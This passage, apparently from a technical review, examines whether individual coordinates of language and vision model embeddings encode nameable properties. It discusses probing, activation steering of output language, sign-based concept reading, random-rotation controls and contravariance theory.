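$$p(h \mid v) = \mathcal{N}(h;\ \mu_v, \Sigma_v).$$

Deleting the other coordinates' entries from the mean $\mu_v$, and their rows and columns from the covariance matrix $\Sigma_v$, gives the probe for a smaller set of coordinates. *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (2022) later introduced another probe whose single set of parameters works for any subset of coordinates.

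Across 36 languages, 35 of the 768 coordinates were enough on average to capture a reasonable amount of the information about a grammatical property, and adding more brought diminishing returns. In English, two coordinates largely separated past from present tense.

Picking the best 35 of 768 coordinates makes even arbitrary axes look informative. Suppose a linear probe on the full embedding detects a yes/no property with 95% accuracy, the noise is equally strong in every direction, and the property's direction is unrelated to the axes. A random 35 coordinates would then give about 64% accuracy. The best 35 would give about 80%, because the 35 largest entries of a random direction account for 26% of its squared length.

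The fair test is to repeat the selection on rotated axes, as for the detector search. The 2020 probe would need no new training for this, because a rotation $Q$ turns the mean into $Q\mu_v$ and the covariance into $Q\Sigma_v Q^{\top}$.

### Does the model use the coordinates that a probe selects?

A ranking that helps a probe may say little about the model. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, identified two problems with the earlier work. ("Neurons" in their title means coordinates.)

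One problem is that the usual test doesn't separate the quality of a ranking from the quality of a probe. Researchers had ranked coordinates with a probe, then judged the ranking by how well the same probe did with the top few. Antverg and Belinkov paired probes with each other's rankings, and added random and reversed rankings. They tried 156 combinations of language, grammatical attribute and layer in multilingual BERT. Only about half showed the expected pattern, in which every proper ranking beat a random one and every reversed ranking did worse than random. In many of the others, the Gaussian probe did better with a random or even a reversed ranking than a linear probe did with its own. Part of the Gaussian probe's advantage came from memorising which words had which label.

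A probe may also find information that the model does not use, and it may give a large weight to a coordinate that only cancels noise, like coordinate 3 in the earlier example $(3a, b, n, 0.2a + n)$.

Antverg and Belinkov proposed a ranking that needs no probe. For a property with two values, it scores each coordinate by the difference between its averages,

$$r_i = \bigl|\,\mathbb{E}[z_i \mid y = 1] - \mathbb{E}[z_i \mid y = 0]\,\bigr|,$$

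and for more values it adds up the differences over all pairs. This ranking wasn't the best for probing. Yet when they altered the top-ranked coordinates inside the model, those chosen by $r_i$ affected its predictions about the property more than those chosen by either probe did.

In the same ranking, Spanish and French shared 70 of their top 100 coordinates for singular and plural, compared with 13 expected by chance. This suggests that the model represents grammatical number similarly in both languages, but it isn't evidence about the axes, because two difference vectors that point in similar directions will tend to share their largest entries on any set of axes. The score also uses raw differences, so it favours coordinates with large values, including the outliers described earlier.

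### Switching the output language

*Language Lives in Sparse Dimensions* (2025) goes further and changes what a model writes. Its method takes only about 50 sentences and no training. To make a model answer in Japanese, for example:

1. Run 50 Japanese sentences through the model and average the token vectors, once at an intermediate layer and once at the final layer.
2. Find the 400 coordinates whose averages differ most between the two layers. A second version compares the final-layer averages of Japanese sentences with those of their English translations.
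3. While the model processes an English prompt, overwrite those 400 coordinates at one layer and leave the rest alone:

$$h_i' = \begin{cases} \alpha\,\mu_i & \text{if } i \text{ is one of the 400,} \\ h_i & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the Japanese average at the final layer and $\alpha$ controls the strength. The translation prompt specified only "a target language", not which one. The table shows how often the output was in the intended language, averaged over French, German, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese.

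| Model | Coordinates overwritten | Chosen by comparing layers | Chosen by comparing languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 400 of 4,096 | 91.1% | 92.6% |
| Llama 2 13B | 400 of 5,120 | 96.9% | 96.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 400 of 4,096 | 93.9% | 76.8% |
| Aya 23 8B | 400 of 4,096 | 55.6% | 61.7% |

Llama 2 7B's F1 score on questions about an English text fell from 51.1 when it answered in English to about 20 when the edit made it answer in another language. Some of that drop comes from the task itself, because the model could no longer copy its answer from the text.

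These experiments show that a tenth of the coordinates is enough to control the output language, but the paper doesn't compare those coordinates with random ones or with rotated axes, so we can't tell whether language is aligned with them. Even if the difference between two languages were a random direction in 4,096 dimensions, its 400 largest entries would hold about 43% of its squared length, and overwriting them would push the model a long way toward the target language. The method might therefore work on rotated axes too.

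Some results suggest concentration in a few coordinates. On Llama 2 7B, the method kept most of its effect when using 50 coordinates instead of 400. Its score, the success rate multiplied by translation quality, was 13.6 with 50 and 15.8 with 400. Random axes explain this result less well, because the 50 largest entries of a random direction would hold only about 10% of its squared length. In Llama 2 13B, most coordinates also changed little between the intermediate and final layers, while a few changed sharply.

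But those few coordinates could be outliers that matter for any language. French and Japanese, the least similar pair among the five languages, still shared 88 of the 400 coordinates chosen for each, more than twice the 39 expected by chance. Chinese and Japanese shared 193. Standardising the coordinates before ranking them would help distinguish such outliers from coordinates specific to a language.

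*Language Defaults Before Content* (Qian and Scherrer, 2026) reports a more recent experiment that seems at first to contradict these results. It studied translation in Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers and 2,560 residual coordinates. In a prompt asking for a translation into another language, Qian and Scherrer replaced the vector at the last token with one from a prompt asking for English. At the layer where the switch first took effect, usually layer 15 to 17, this put 76 to 97% of the outputs into English. An average of the English-prompt vectors over many texts also worked, so the replacement didn't have to come from the same text. Adding the average difference between the vectors for the two kinds of prompt, which is a single direction, worked too.

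They then tried to reproduce the switch with features from a sparse autoencoder. At each layer they picked three to seven features they had checked by hand for a link to the relevant languages. Removing the old language's features, adding English ones, or doing both left the share of English outputs at its usual 0 to 5%. Using up to 100 features or making the edit four times as strong didn't help.

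One method edits coordinates and the other edits autoencoder features. Coordinates form a complete set of perpendicular axes, so 400 of them will capture part of nearly any direction, but a handful of the autoencoder's 262,000 features can miss the relevant direction almost entirely. In Gemma's layer 15, where the switch to English was taking effect, the 50 best features together captured only 48% of the squared length of the language difference, compared with 80% two layers earlier.

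Qian and Scherrer also set a harder task. The 2025 prompt left the language open, but theirs named the target language and gave five examples, so the edit had to override an instruction. It also changed the vector at only one token. Qian and Scherrer caution that another dictionary of features might succeed, or that the signal might also be present at other tokens. Their result shows that a single direction can control a property even though no small set of known features reproduces its effect, but it doesn't show that 400 coordinates would fail.

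Closely related languages, such as Norwegian Nynorsk and Swedish, showed the opposite combination. In layers 24 and 25, 50 features captured 91 to 95% of the difference between the languages, but editing them didn't change the output language. Even replacing the last token's whole vector changed it in only 6 to 7% of cases, so by that point the vector barely controlled the output language.

### Reading concepts from signs alone

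Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026), in *The Signs Were Always There*, make the boldest case for native coordinates. They keep only the sign of each coordinate and still recover a great deal of meaning.

Their method runs each token in the vocabulary through the model by itself and records the signs. For a concept such as "animal", let $p_i$ be the share of animal tokens for which coordinate $i$ is positive, and $q_i$ the share among all other tokens. The coordinate's score is

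$$\text{Score}_i = \frac{1 + |p_i - q_i|}{2}.$$

If coordinate 40 is positive for 90% of animal words and 20% of other words, its score is 0.85. All coordinates that score at least 0.75 become part of the concept's "feature", each with an expected sign. The method then rates a new token by the share of these coordinates that have the expected sign.

Nalagatla and colleagues tested 175 concepts, including emotions, professions and programming terms. They also replaced each coordinate of a model's final vector with its sign and checked whether the original top-ranked next token stayed in the top five.

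| Model | Coordinates | Average AUC for concepts | Best single coordinate, average score | First choice still in top five: all signs | First choice still in top five: signs of the 800 largest coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 2,560 | 0.999 | 0.877 | 67% | 79% |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 2,560 | 1.000 | 0.874 | 80% | 89% |
| Mistral 7B | 4,096 | 0.998 | 0.854 | 93.5% | 93% |
| Qwen3-32B | 5,120 | 0.999 | 0.871 | 55.5% | 75.5% |

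On Gemma, the method reached an AUC of 0.990 for tokens it hadn't used to choose the coordinates, so overfitting alone doesn't explain the concept results. Telling a concept's tokens from the rest of the vocabulary is fairly easy, but the average AUC was still 0.977 when the other tokens came from related concepts (for example, weapons and vehicles).

The paper concludes that individual dimensions work like separately readable binary registers. Its controls include untrained models, random sets of tokens and signs shuffled between coordinates, all of which did far worse. None of the controls rotates the axes, so they don't test whether the native coordinates are special.

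### Signs also work on rotated axes

Take two vectors separated by an angle $t$, in radians, and one randomly oriented axis. The vectors have different signs on that axis only if the boundary between its positive and negative sides passes between them. In the plane that contains both vectors, this boundary is a line at a random angle, and it separates them for a share $t/\pi$ of all possible angles. So

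$$\Pr(\text{same sign}) = 1 - \frac{t}{\pi}.$$

Counting matching signs therefore estimates the angle between two vectors. Vectors 60 degrees apart should match on two thirds of their coordinates. With 2,560 randomly oriented axes, the measured share is typically off by about one percentage point, which puts the estimated angle within about two degrees. If animal words point in similar directions, their signs will largely agree after any rotation, and a method that counts matching signs can recognise them.

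The same reasoning applies to next-token prediction. A vector of 2,560 normally distributed entries has a cosine similarity of about $\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.80$ with the vector of its signs, while two unrelated vectors of that dimension have a similarity close to 0. The model scores each possible next token with a dot product, so replacing the vector with its signs should preserve many of the model's predictions. Shuffling the signs gives an unrelated vector whichever axes are used, so it ruins the predictions.

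Even if the axes were random, using fewer signs could help. Keeping the signs of the 800 largest entries out of 2,560 and setting the rest to zero would raise the similarity from 0.80 to 0.86, and both models of that size did improve. With 4,096 coordinates, the similarity would fall slightly, to 0.78, and Mistral's result barely changed. For Qwen3-32B, it should fall to 0.74, but the predictions improved by 20 points. That model's coordinates evidently differ from random ones, perhaps because a few very large values contain most of the signal. As with the outliers, that wouldn't show that each coordinate has a meaning.

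Nalagatla and colleagues also report that a small neural network did no better than logistic regression at recognising concepts, and infer that the model doesn't need a learned rotation. But logistic regression does equally well on rotated axes, so the comparison shows only that concepts are close to linearly separable.

The scores for single coordinates are more interesting because they do depend on the axes. A coordinate that is positive for exactly half of the other tokens can't score above 0.75, since $p_i$ and $q_i$ can then differ by at most 0.5. The best coordinates must therefore have mostly one sign across the vocabulary and mostly the opposite sign for the concept. Rotated axes might produce fewer such coordinates, but we can't tell without testing them. The paper's baseline of 0.63 to 0.65 comes from random sets of tokens on the native axes, so comparing scores with it shows only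 that the concepts are real groups.

### Flipping hundreds of signs

Nalagatla and colleagues then flipped the signs of a concept's coordinates while each model was running. This lowered the model's scores for words belonging to the concept by about 5 to 22 points on average, depending on the model. Flipping coordinates that belonged only to another concept had much less effect.

Random flips lowered some scores in the detailed results, although the paper describes them as having no effect. In Gemma, they lowered scores by 2 to 4 points, compared with 19 to 24 for flips of the concept's own coordinates. For countries in Mistral, the drops were 3.9 points for random flips and 6.2 for the concept's own coordinates. In two of the 20 combinations of model and concept, flipping the concept's own coordinates hardly changed the score or moved it in the wrong direction.

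The effect appeared only after about 200 to 500 coordinates had been flipped, and even 200 is 8% of Gemma's coordinates. Flipping coordinate $i$ changes it by $-2h_i$, so flipping hundreds of coordinates that agree with a concept's pattern moves the vector backwards along one direction spread across many coordinates. A distributed property would behave this way, and the result is difficult to reconcile with a concept stored on a few coordinates.

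Forcing the coordinates towards their expected signs didn't make the model mention the concept, since most already had the right sign. To make the model mention it, Nalagatla and colleagues used the unembedding to work out which pattern of signs favours the concept's words, then pushed 150 to 300 inputs of the attention output matrix towards that pattern in each of several layers. This produced fluent text about the concept in 60 to 77% of trials, though not by changing a few residual coordinates.

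They conclude that models read and write concepts through nearly separate sets of coordinates, because the rank correlation between the two was only 0.01 to 0.11. This is weak evidence, because the correlation compares how strongly a coordinate indicates a concept, ignoring its sign, with whether its writing direction is positive or negative. It could be close to zero even if the same coordinates were used for both reading and writing. A better indication is that the top coordinates for writing identified the concept with an average AUC of only 0.55 to 0.61, where 0.5 is chance.

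### Do images show the same pattern?

Image embeddings allow a more direct test, because a researcher can change one property of an image without changing the others. In *Transformation Behavior of Images in Latent Space*, Zöllner, Motiwala and colleagues (2026) flipped, cropped and recoloured microscope images of tissue, and measured how much each coordinate of the embedding changed. If a coordinate encoded only colour, for example, it should change when the image is recoloured but not when it is flipped.

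They tested three Vision Transformers and four ResNet50s, an older convolutional design. In all seven encoders, a few coordinates changed most, but no coordinate stayed completely fixed under any transformation. The changes were spread more evenly in the Vision Transformers than in most of the ResNets. This fits the difference in architecture, since a standard ResNet50 takes its embedding from units after applying a nonlinear function to each one, while a Vision Transformer takes it from a residual stream.

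Zöllner and colleagues also listed the ten coordinates that changed most under each transformation and measured how much the lists overlapped, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical lists. The Vision Transformers scored 0.09 to 0.18 and the ResNets 0.27 to 0.46. Zöllner and colleagues take low overlap as a sign of better disentanglement, but it can also arise when many coordinates change by similar amounts, as they did in H-optimus-0, the model with the lowest overlap. Small differences then determine which coordinates make the top ten, so the lists would differ even if every transformation affected the whole embedding. High overlap is ambiguous too, because a coordinate with a large range can top every list without encoding any of the properties.

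### Reading, changing and removing

The hypothesis of Kuznetsov and colleagues concerns removal, the most demanding of the three. Suppose 800 coordinates all equal $a$, which is $+1$ or $-1$, and a later layer adds them up. A probe can read $a$ from any one coordinate. Flipping the sign of 200 coordinates only reduces the sum from $800a$ to $400a$, and changing the sign of the sum takes more than 400 flips. Removing $a$ requires deleting all 800 coordinates, because a retrained probe could recover it from any that remained.

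The LSTM experiments show this gap. The top tenth of the translation model's units predicted parts of speech well, but the bottom tenth also did after retraining, so deleting the best units would have left plenty of part-of-speech information behind. Overwriting 400 coordinates switches a Llama model's language, but *Language Lives* doesn't test whether a probe could still identify the original language from the other 3,696.

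Nalagatla and colleagues tested selective removal by subtracting from Gemma's vectors the sign patterns most associated with a class of text. They compared the fall in accuracy for that class with the average fall for the others. Removing one or two patterns had no selective effect. Removing 50 lowered accuracy on the intended class by 4.4 percentage points more than on the others, compared with 2.7 points for 50 features of a sparse autoencoder. The edits were small, at most 2.4% of a vector's length, so larger ones might remove more. But each pattern spans many coordinates, and removing even 50 of them left most of the class information in place.

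## Do properties align better with the native axes than with rotated ones?

In November 2026, de Varda and colleagues reported that, across 12 language models, the single coordinate that best tracks a linguistic property does so only slightly better than the best axis after a random rotation, and much worse than an axis fitted to the property. The experiments on detectors, output languages and concept signs lack this control.

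A native axis could be special because separately trained models develop coordinates that respond to the same sentences, even if nobody can say what those coordinates track. It could also be special because it matches a property that people can name, such as tense. Kuznetsov and colleagues' hypothesis is about nameable properties, but the same procedure can test for both possibilities.

### Finding the best axis, then rotating

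For a target such as whether a sentence is grammatical, the test has four steps:

1. Run sentences through a model and record the residual stream after each block, averaged over tokens.
2. On 60% of the sentences, find the coordinate that correlates most strongly with the target, positively or negatively.
3. On a separate 20%, measure how well that same coordinate correlates with the target.
4. Apply a random rotation $Q$ to all the vectors and repeat steps 2 and 3, choosing the best axis afresh.

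For a vector $z$ and a target $y$, the score is

$$s(Q) = \pm\,\rho_{\text{test}}\big((Qz)_{i^*},\, y\big), \qquad i^* = \arg\max_i \big|\rho_{\text{train}}\big((Qz)_i,\, y\big)\big|,$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation and the sign is the one found in training. If the native axes were arbitrary, the score without rotation would be about the same as the average score over random rotations.

Picking the best of several hundred axes helps the rotated basis as much as the native one, because both have the same number to choose from.

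The test also includes partial rotations, which *Soft Matching Distance* (Khosla and Williams, 2023) applied to image-recognition networks. A rotation in many dimensions consists of separate turns within planes, and a partial rotation makes only a fraction $\alpha$ of each turn. At $\alpha = 0.5$, a 60-degree turn becomes a 30-degree turn. If the native axes matter, the score should fall gradually as $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1.

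Outlier dimensions could bias the comparison in favor of the native axes. Take the embedding $(20n,\ a+b,\ a-b)$, where $a$, $b$ and $n$ are independent and each is $+1$ or $-1$. No single coordinate equals the property $a$, but the second and third each correlate with it at 0.71. A random rotation mixes $20n$ into nearly every axis, so the correlations with $a$ usually drop well below that. The native axes then look better aligned with $a$ only because an unrelated coordinate is large.

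De Varda and colleagues left out the first token, and the last if it was punctuation or a special token, to avoid massive activations. They also standardised every coordinate, which removes differences in scale between coordinates as long as it is done before the rotation.

### Do separately trained models share axes?

The 12 models are four sizes of GPT-2, two of Llama 3.2, three of Mamba, and one each of Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Pythia. Mamba has no attention blocks and instead keeps a running summary of the text. All 12 process text from left to right and predict the next token.

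To test whether axes recur across models, de Varda and colleagues compared Pythia-160M with each of the other 11 models and with a second Pythia-160M trained from a different random seed. They used 627 sentences and took each coordinate of the other model in turn as the target. The average correlation was 0.27 on the native axes and 0.25 after a full random rotation. The difference was 0.021 (95% confidence interval 0.016 to 0.027) and was positive in all 12 pairs. The two Pythia-160M models had the highest correlation, 0.30, but rotation lowered it by about as much as it did for the other pairs.

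Matching each coordinate to its best counterpart allows for any reordering, which Oskin's comparison of two seeds did not.

A correlation of 0.27 is little evidence of how much two models have in common. Suppose a coordinate in one model tracks a single feature, while its best match in the other mixes that feature equally with two more. The two coordinates correlate at only $1/\sqrt3 \approx 0.58$, although both models represent the feature perfectly. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (Longon, Klindt and Khosla, 2025) derives this effect and reproduces it in small networks that compress 64 features into fewer neurons. In pairs trained from different seeds, almost every neuron's arrangement of the shared features had a similarity below 0.5 to that of its best counterpart. Agreement between networks with 16 or 32 neurons rose sharply when sparse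 autoencoder features replaced the neurons.

Khosla and Williams point out that the score also favours wide models, because each target can be matched against more coordinates. Rotation leaves the width unchanged, so neither problem explains why the native axes score higher than rotated ones.

Comparing the models with human brain scans gave a similar result. Nine people had read the same 627 sentences in an fMRI scanner, which measures blood flow in small cubes of tissue called voxels. The analysis covered the voxels in each person's language areas that responded most consistently. Rotating a model's axes lowered the average correlation with a voxel from 0.065 to 0.054 in one experiment and from 0.071 to 0.052 in another. The correlation fell for all 12 models in both experiments.

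These correlations are tiny partly because the scans are noisy. A selected voxel's responses to the same sentences in two sessions correlated at about 0.09 in one experiment and 0.13 in the other. Even a perfect prediction of the underlying response would therefore correlate at only about 0.5 with the average of three sessions.

Shared axes aren't necessarily meaningful. The sentences ranged from 5 to 20 words, and earlier studies found coordinates that track position and word frequency. A coordinate that tracked sentence length in every model would raise the native scores without encoding any information about syntax or topic.

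### Do nameable properties favour the native axes?

Tests with known properties bear more directly on the hypothesis. Three use pairs that differ in one detail. The first tests whether an invented word has the right ending, the second whether a sentence is grammatical, and the third whether a phrase puts a thing in the right category (caterpillars among insects rather than gems). Two more tests use ratings of 13,372 words. The perceptual ratings describe how strongly people experience a thing through each of six senses, and the affective ratings describe how pleasant, arousing and controllable it feels.

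The table shows how much higher the native axes scored than random rotations, and the score of the best rotation an optimiser found. All values are correlations.

| Property | Native advantage, all layers | Models with an advantage | Native advantage, last layer | Score after best rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word endings | 0.038 | 11 of 12 | 0.084 | 0.68 |
| Grammaticality | 0.018 | 12 of 12 | 0.027 | 0.78 |
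| Category membership | 0.046 | 10 of 12 | 0.023 | 0.59 |
| Perceptual ratings | 0.054 | 11 of 12 | 0.042 | 0.60 |
| Affective ratings | 0.032 | 9 of 12 | 0.033 | 0.60 |

The direction of the effect is hard to doubt. With the other models and the two brain experiments included, the average advantage was positive for each of the eight targets at all four depths examined. Chance would rarely produce that. But the 12 models aren't 12 independent pieces of evidence, since seven are GPT-2s or Mambas of different sizes.

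The native axes had the smallest advantage for syntax, which matters because sentence structure is one of the properties that coordinate removal was supposed to delete. Across 12 grammatical constructions, the advantage ranged from 0.003 to 0.045 and was statistically significant in eight. It tended to be larger for errors in word form, such as those in irregular participles or subject-verb agreement, than for violations of purely structural rules, such as those governing what a reflexive pronoun can refer to. If any part of grammar lies partly along the coordinates, it is more likely to be word forms than the arrangement of phrases.

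### An axis fitted to the property does much better

The optimised rotation starts from the native axes and changes them step by step to raise the matching score. To make sure that every step remains a rotation, the method writes

$$Q = e^{S}, \qquad S^{\top} = -S.$$

Any matrix $S$ with this symmetry gives a valid rotation, so the optimiser can adjust its entries freely without changing any distances. The optimiser fits $S$ on the training sentences and uses a separate set of sentences to determine when to stop. The score is computed on the test sentences.

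The best rotation beat the native axes for every model and every target, by a large margin for properties and a smaller one for the brain. Across all voxels in the language areas, the average correlation in the first experiment was 0.037 after random rotation, 0.044 on the native axes and 0.057 after the best rotation. In the second experiment, the values were 0.036, 0.047 and 0.067. The native axes were therefore about a third of the way from random to optimal. De Varda and colleagues call such axes "partially canonical".

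For a single yes/no property, though, the optimal rotation is a very high standard, because it only has to point one axis along the direction that best separates the two classes, which is roughly what a linear probe finds. Native axes could match it only if training had happened to assign a coordinate to exactly that property, and training did not use those labels.

A single rotation fitted to all 16 property tasks together did almost exactly as well as a separate rotation for each task, with no score differing by more than 0.015. The smallest models have 768 coordinates, enough to give each of the tasks' 23 labels and ratings its own axis, and the directions evidently overlap little enough to allow this. The models therefore have a set of axes that suits all these properties, but it isn't the native one, much as in the rotated example with $a$ and $b$.

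### Sparser weights

Finding the best single coordinate would miss a property spread over a few coordinates, so De Varda and colleagues also trained linear probes on all of them. They used kurtosis, the statistic also used to find the outliers, to measure how unevenly the probes' weights were distributed. They standardised the coordinates first so that differences in scale wouldn't affect the weights.

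In every model, the weights were more concentrated on the native axes than on randomly rotated ones, for both the yes/no properties and the ratings. This is the result most favourable to the hypothesis, which requires only that a property occupy a small set of coordinates.

It still doesn't show that deleting a small set of coordinates would remove the property, because a probe can put nearly all its weight on one coordinate while a faint copy of the property remains elsewhere, as in the earlier embedding $(3a,\ b,\ n,\ 0.2a+n)$. A probe's weights also don't show which coordinates the model's later layers read. The paper suggests that concentrated information might reduce interference between properties, but says this is untested.

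### The preference grows during training

The native axes gain most of their advantage during training, which suggests that the architecture alone does not make them special. In pairs of untrained Pythia models that differed only in their seeds, the native advantage averaged 0.003 across five sizes, too small to distinguish from zero. By the end of training, it had risen in all five sizes, to an average of 0.014. Most of the growth came after about step 30,000 of 143,000 (roughly 60 billion tokens), and it continued to the last checkpoint.

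In the four larger sizes, however, overall similarity, as measured by the matching scores, peaked within the first 2,000 steps on both native and rotated axes, then fell and partly recovered. The gap between the native and rotated scores grew slowly throughout. Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025), in *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, allowed any rotation between two Pythia models and also found that agreement on geometry rose early, until about 10 billion tokens, then levelled off or declined slightly.

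So models develop a similar overall geometry long before most of their weak agreement on axes appears. We would expect this slow build-up if something in training, such as the Adam optimiser, pushed the models towards their axes at every step. A briefly trained model could therefore show no alignment with its axes even if it would develop some with more training.

### How much would deletion gain?

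De Varda and colleagues measured how well axes match properties, but they didn't remove any coordinates or check what a new probe could recover. Their Transformers are all decoders, the type for which Kuznetsov and colleagues found no benefit from coordinate removal, so the study doesn't cover BERT, RoBERTa or any other encoder. BERT's axes could be more meaningful, since its normalisation acts directly on the coordinates of the residual stream, but nobody has run the rotation test on BERT.

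A rough calculation shows that an advantage of 0.05 implies little. Suppose a model has 768 uncorrelated coordinates with equal variance, and the best direction in the space correlates with a property at 0.6, as it did for the perceptual ratings. After a random rotation, the largest entry of that direction's unit vector would be about 0.12, so the best single axis would correlate with the property at about $0.6 \times 0.12 = 0.07$.

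If the property instead lay evenly on three native coordinates, each of those entries in its direction would be $1/\sqrt3 \approx 0.58$, and the best coordinate would correlate at about 0.35. The native advantage would exceed 0.25, about five times the largest average in the table. An entry of only 0.21 on one coordinate would produce the measured 0.054. Deleting that coordinate would remove about 4% of the direction's squared length.

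These figures are approximate because real coordinates are correlated with one another. Averages can also hide exceptions. The advantage for word endings reached 0.084 in the last layer, and one property in one model might be far better aligned. But if properties such as grammaticality or word meaning were typically located on two or three coordinates, the test would have produced much larger numbers.

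### Image networks have stronger axes

The native axes have a much clearer advantage in older image-recognition networks. Kapoor and colleagues trained pairs of convolutional networks from different seeds and matched their units one to one. In VGG19, the average correlation between matched units ranged from 0.29 to 0.80 across layers, but only from 0.17 to 0.56 after the researchers randomly rotated one network's units. Depending on the layer, the native score was 42 to 90% higher than the rotated one, compared with about 8% higher in the language-model comparison.

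The preference for native axes doesn't require labelled training data or identical architectures. In a ResNet50 that learned from unlabelled images, rotation lowered the score by about 15% on average. Khosla and Williams had found shared axes between networks with different architectures, and between networks trained on different image sets.

Kapoor and colleagues point to the ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, so no unit can be negative after it. A 45-degree rotation turns $(1, 0)$ into $(0.71, 0.71)$, which a ReLU can output, but it turns $(0, 1)$ into $(-0.71, 0.71)$, which a ReLU can't. If the activations cover the whole range of non-negative values, the only rotations or reflections that keep them non-negative are those that just reorder the units.

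The brain's sensory areas also seem to have strongly preferred axes. In *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) found axes that matched between people, between artificial networks, and between brains and networks trained on the same kind of input. When Kapoor and colleagues compared the visual areas of four people, matching voxels directly worked nearly as well as allowing any rotation, so the native axes were close to the best possible.

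According to de Varda and colleagues, this closeness to the optimum is the main difference between the sensory systems and the language models. They suggest that language may require more sharing because the same vector has to carry word forms, syntax, meaning and the wider context.

The difference may have more to do with which activations the researchers studied than with whether the models processed images or language. In the convolutional networks, a nonlinear function fixes the units' axes, as it does for MLP neurons, while the language study used the residual stream. Vision Transformers help separate the two explanations because they process images but keep a residual stream. Kapoor and colleagues found that rotation made no measurable difference at any layer of these models. If images alone favoured strong axes, these models should have had them too, so the architecture probably matters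 more than the type of data.

This result is compatible with the language result, despite the apparent contradiction. The vision test used the vector of one special token, matched units strictly one to one, and used models trained for only 25 passes through the data. It could easily have missed an advantage as small as 0.02, which took tens of billions of tokens to develop in language models.

### Does theory predict shared axes?

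Rosa Cao and Dan Yamins proposed the *contravariance principle*, the idea that harder tasks have fewer solutions. If only a few arrangements inside a network of a given size can solve a task, separately trained networks should resemble one another. Yamins and Nayebi (2026) developed this idea into theorems about individual axes in *Contravariance Theory*.

They call layers in two networks *weakly aligned* if a linear map plus a constant shift turns one layer's activations into the other's, and *strongly aligned* if every unit in one layer is a rescaled copy of a unit in the other. Their first theorem is that if two networks are weakly aligned at two successive layers, with a function such as the ReLU in between, then every unit that the task uses must be strongly aligned.

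An example with two inputs, $x$ and $y$, shows why. Suppose network A computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(y)$, while network B computes

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\frac{x+y}{\sqrt2}\right) \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\frac{x-y}{\sqrt2}\right).$$

Before the ReLU, B's values are A's values on rotated axes, so the networks are weakly aligned. After it, A's outputs have creases, where the slope changes suddenly, along $x = 0$ and $y = 0$, and B's have creases along $x = -y$ and $x = y$. A weighted sum of B's outputs can have creases only along B's lines, so no linear map can turn B's outputs into A's. If two networks still agree up to a linear map after the ReLU, their creases must coincide, and so their units must match.

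The theorem also implies that if solving the task to a given standard requires at least $m$ units in a layer of $d$, then at least a fraction $m/d$ of the axes must match. For example, a task that needed 2,400 of a layer's 3,072 neurons would force at least 78% of them to match. Harder tasks produce more agreement in the sense that they require more units, which raises this minimum.

A second theorem explains why the layers would be weakly aligned to begin with. If networks without redundant units agree at the last layer, they must also agree at the layer before it, and so on back through the network. Yamins and Nayebi call this "zippering" and show that exceptions are vanishingly rare among all possible weight settings, though training might be more likely to produce some settings than others.

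Real networks agree only approximately and may have many redundant units. The paper proves weaker versions of its results that cover approximate agreement, but it doesn't calculate the constants in them, so the theory can't yet predict the size of the correlation.

For Transformers, the theory predicts that MLP neurons match from one model to another. Whole attention heads should also match, although the vectors inside a head can rotate. The residual stream should match only up to a linear map, because nothing fixes its coordinates. Yamins and Nayebi therefore attribute the negative result for vision Transformers to looking in the wrong part of the network.

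The small preference in language models' residual streams goes beyond this prediction but doesn't refute it, because the theorems establish where shared axes must appear without ruling out axes that arise for other reasons. De Varda and colleagues suggest that some residual coordinates inherit their behaviour from neurons. If Adam's separate step sizes led a coordinate to take most of its input from a few neurons, and those neurons matched across models, the coordinate would also match, though weakly.

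Inheritance of this kind would be weak. If a coordinate drew equally on 48 independent neurons (the number in the earlier estimate for BERT), its correlation with each would be only $1/\sqrt{48} \approx 0.14$.

Running the rotation test on the MLP neurons of the same Transformers would test both ideas. The theory implies that the native axes should have a much larger advantage there than in the residual stream. If inheritance is the cause, the residual coordinates with the largest advantage should also draw on the fewest neurons.

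## Do learned directions separate properties better than coordinates?

Directions fitted to a property usually separate it from other properties better than the best set of coordinates does, and they need fewer dimensions. The optimised rotations of 12 language models already matched properties better than the native axes did. Other experiments remove a property along fitted directions, or swap it from one text to another. Their results suggest that Transformers represent many properties separately, as Kuznetsov and colleagues supposed, but mostly along directions other than the coordinates.

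### Few dimensions, many coordinates

Hernandez and Andreas (2021), in *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations*, measured how many dimensions it takes to predict a property when those dimensions can be any directions in the vector space, not only the original coordinates. They took word vectors from BERT and from ELMo, an older model built on LSTMs. For each number of dimensions $k$, they trained a matrix that compressed a vector to $k$ numbers, together with a small neural network that predicted the property from those numbers. They then looked for the smallest $k$ with accuracy within 5 percentage points of the best.

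Part of speech, with 45 possible tags, needed only 4 to 10 of BERT's 768 dimensions, depending on the layer. The grammatical relation between two words, with 45 labels, needed 5 or 6. In a control task that gave each word an arbitrary tag, the probe needed 26 to 256 dimensions and was still less accurate than on real parts of speech, so the probe's flexibility alone doesn't explain the low numbers.

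Hernandez and Andreas tested the native axes by taking a trained 10-dimensional probe and zeroing its input coordinates one at a time, always choosing the one that lowered accuracy least. For part of speech, they could reduce every layer to 512 coordinates without losing much accuracy. For grammatical relations, accuracy began to fall as soon as they started removing coordinates. Overall, the probes needed more than half of the coordinates.

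The contrast between 10 directions and over 384 coordinates exaggerates the difference. Hernandez and Andreas trained a new probe for every number of directions but never retrained the probe after deleting coordinates, and retraining can make a large difference, as it did in the LSTM experiments. Their greedy search could also have missed smaller sets of coordinates, so they treat their figure as an upper bound. Their result does show that a few directions are enough. But they didn't repeat the deletion on rotated axes, so it doesn't rule out that the native axes are better than random ones.

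Their removal experiment is more striking. They found a 4-dimensional subspace that distinguishes types of noun, such as singular and plural, and a 3-dimensional one that distinguishes types of verb. If the columns of $U$ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning one of these subspaces, then

$$z' = (I - UU^{\top})\,z$$

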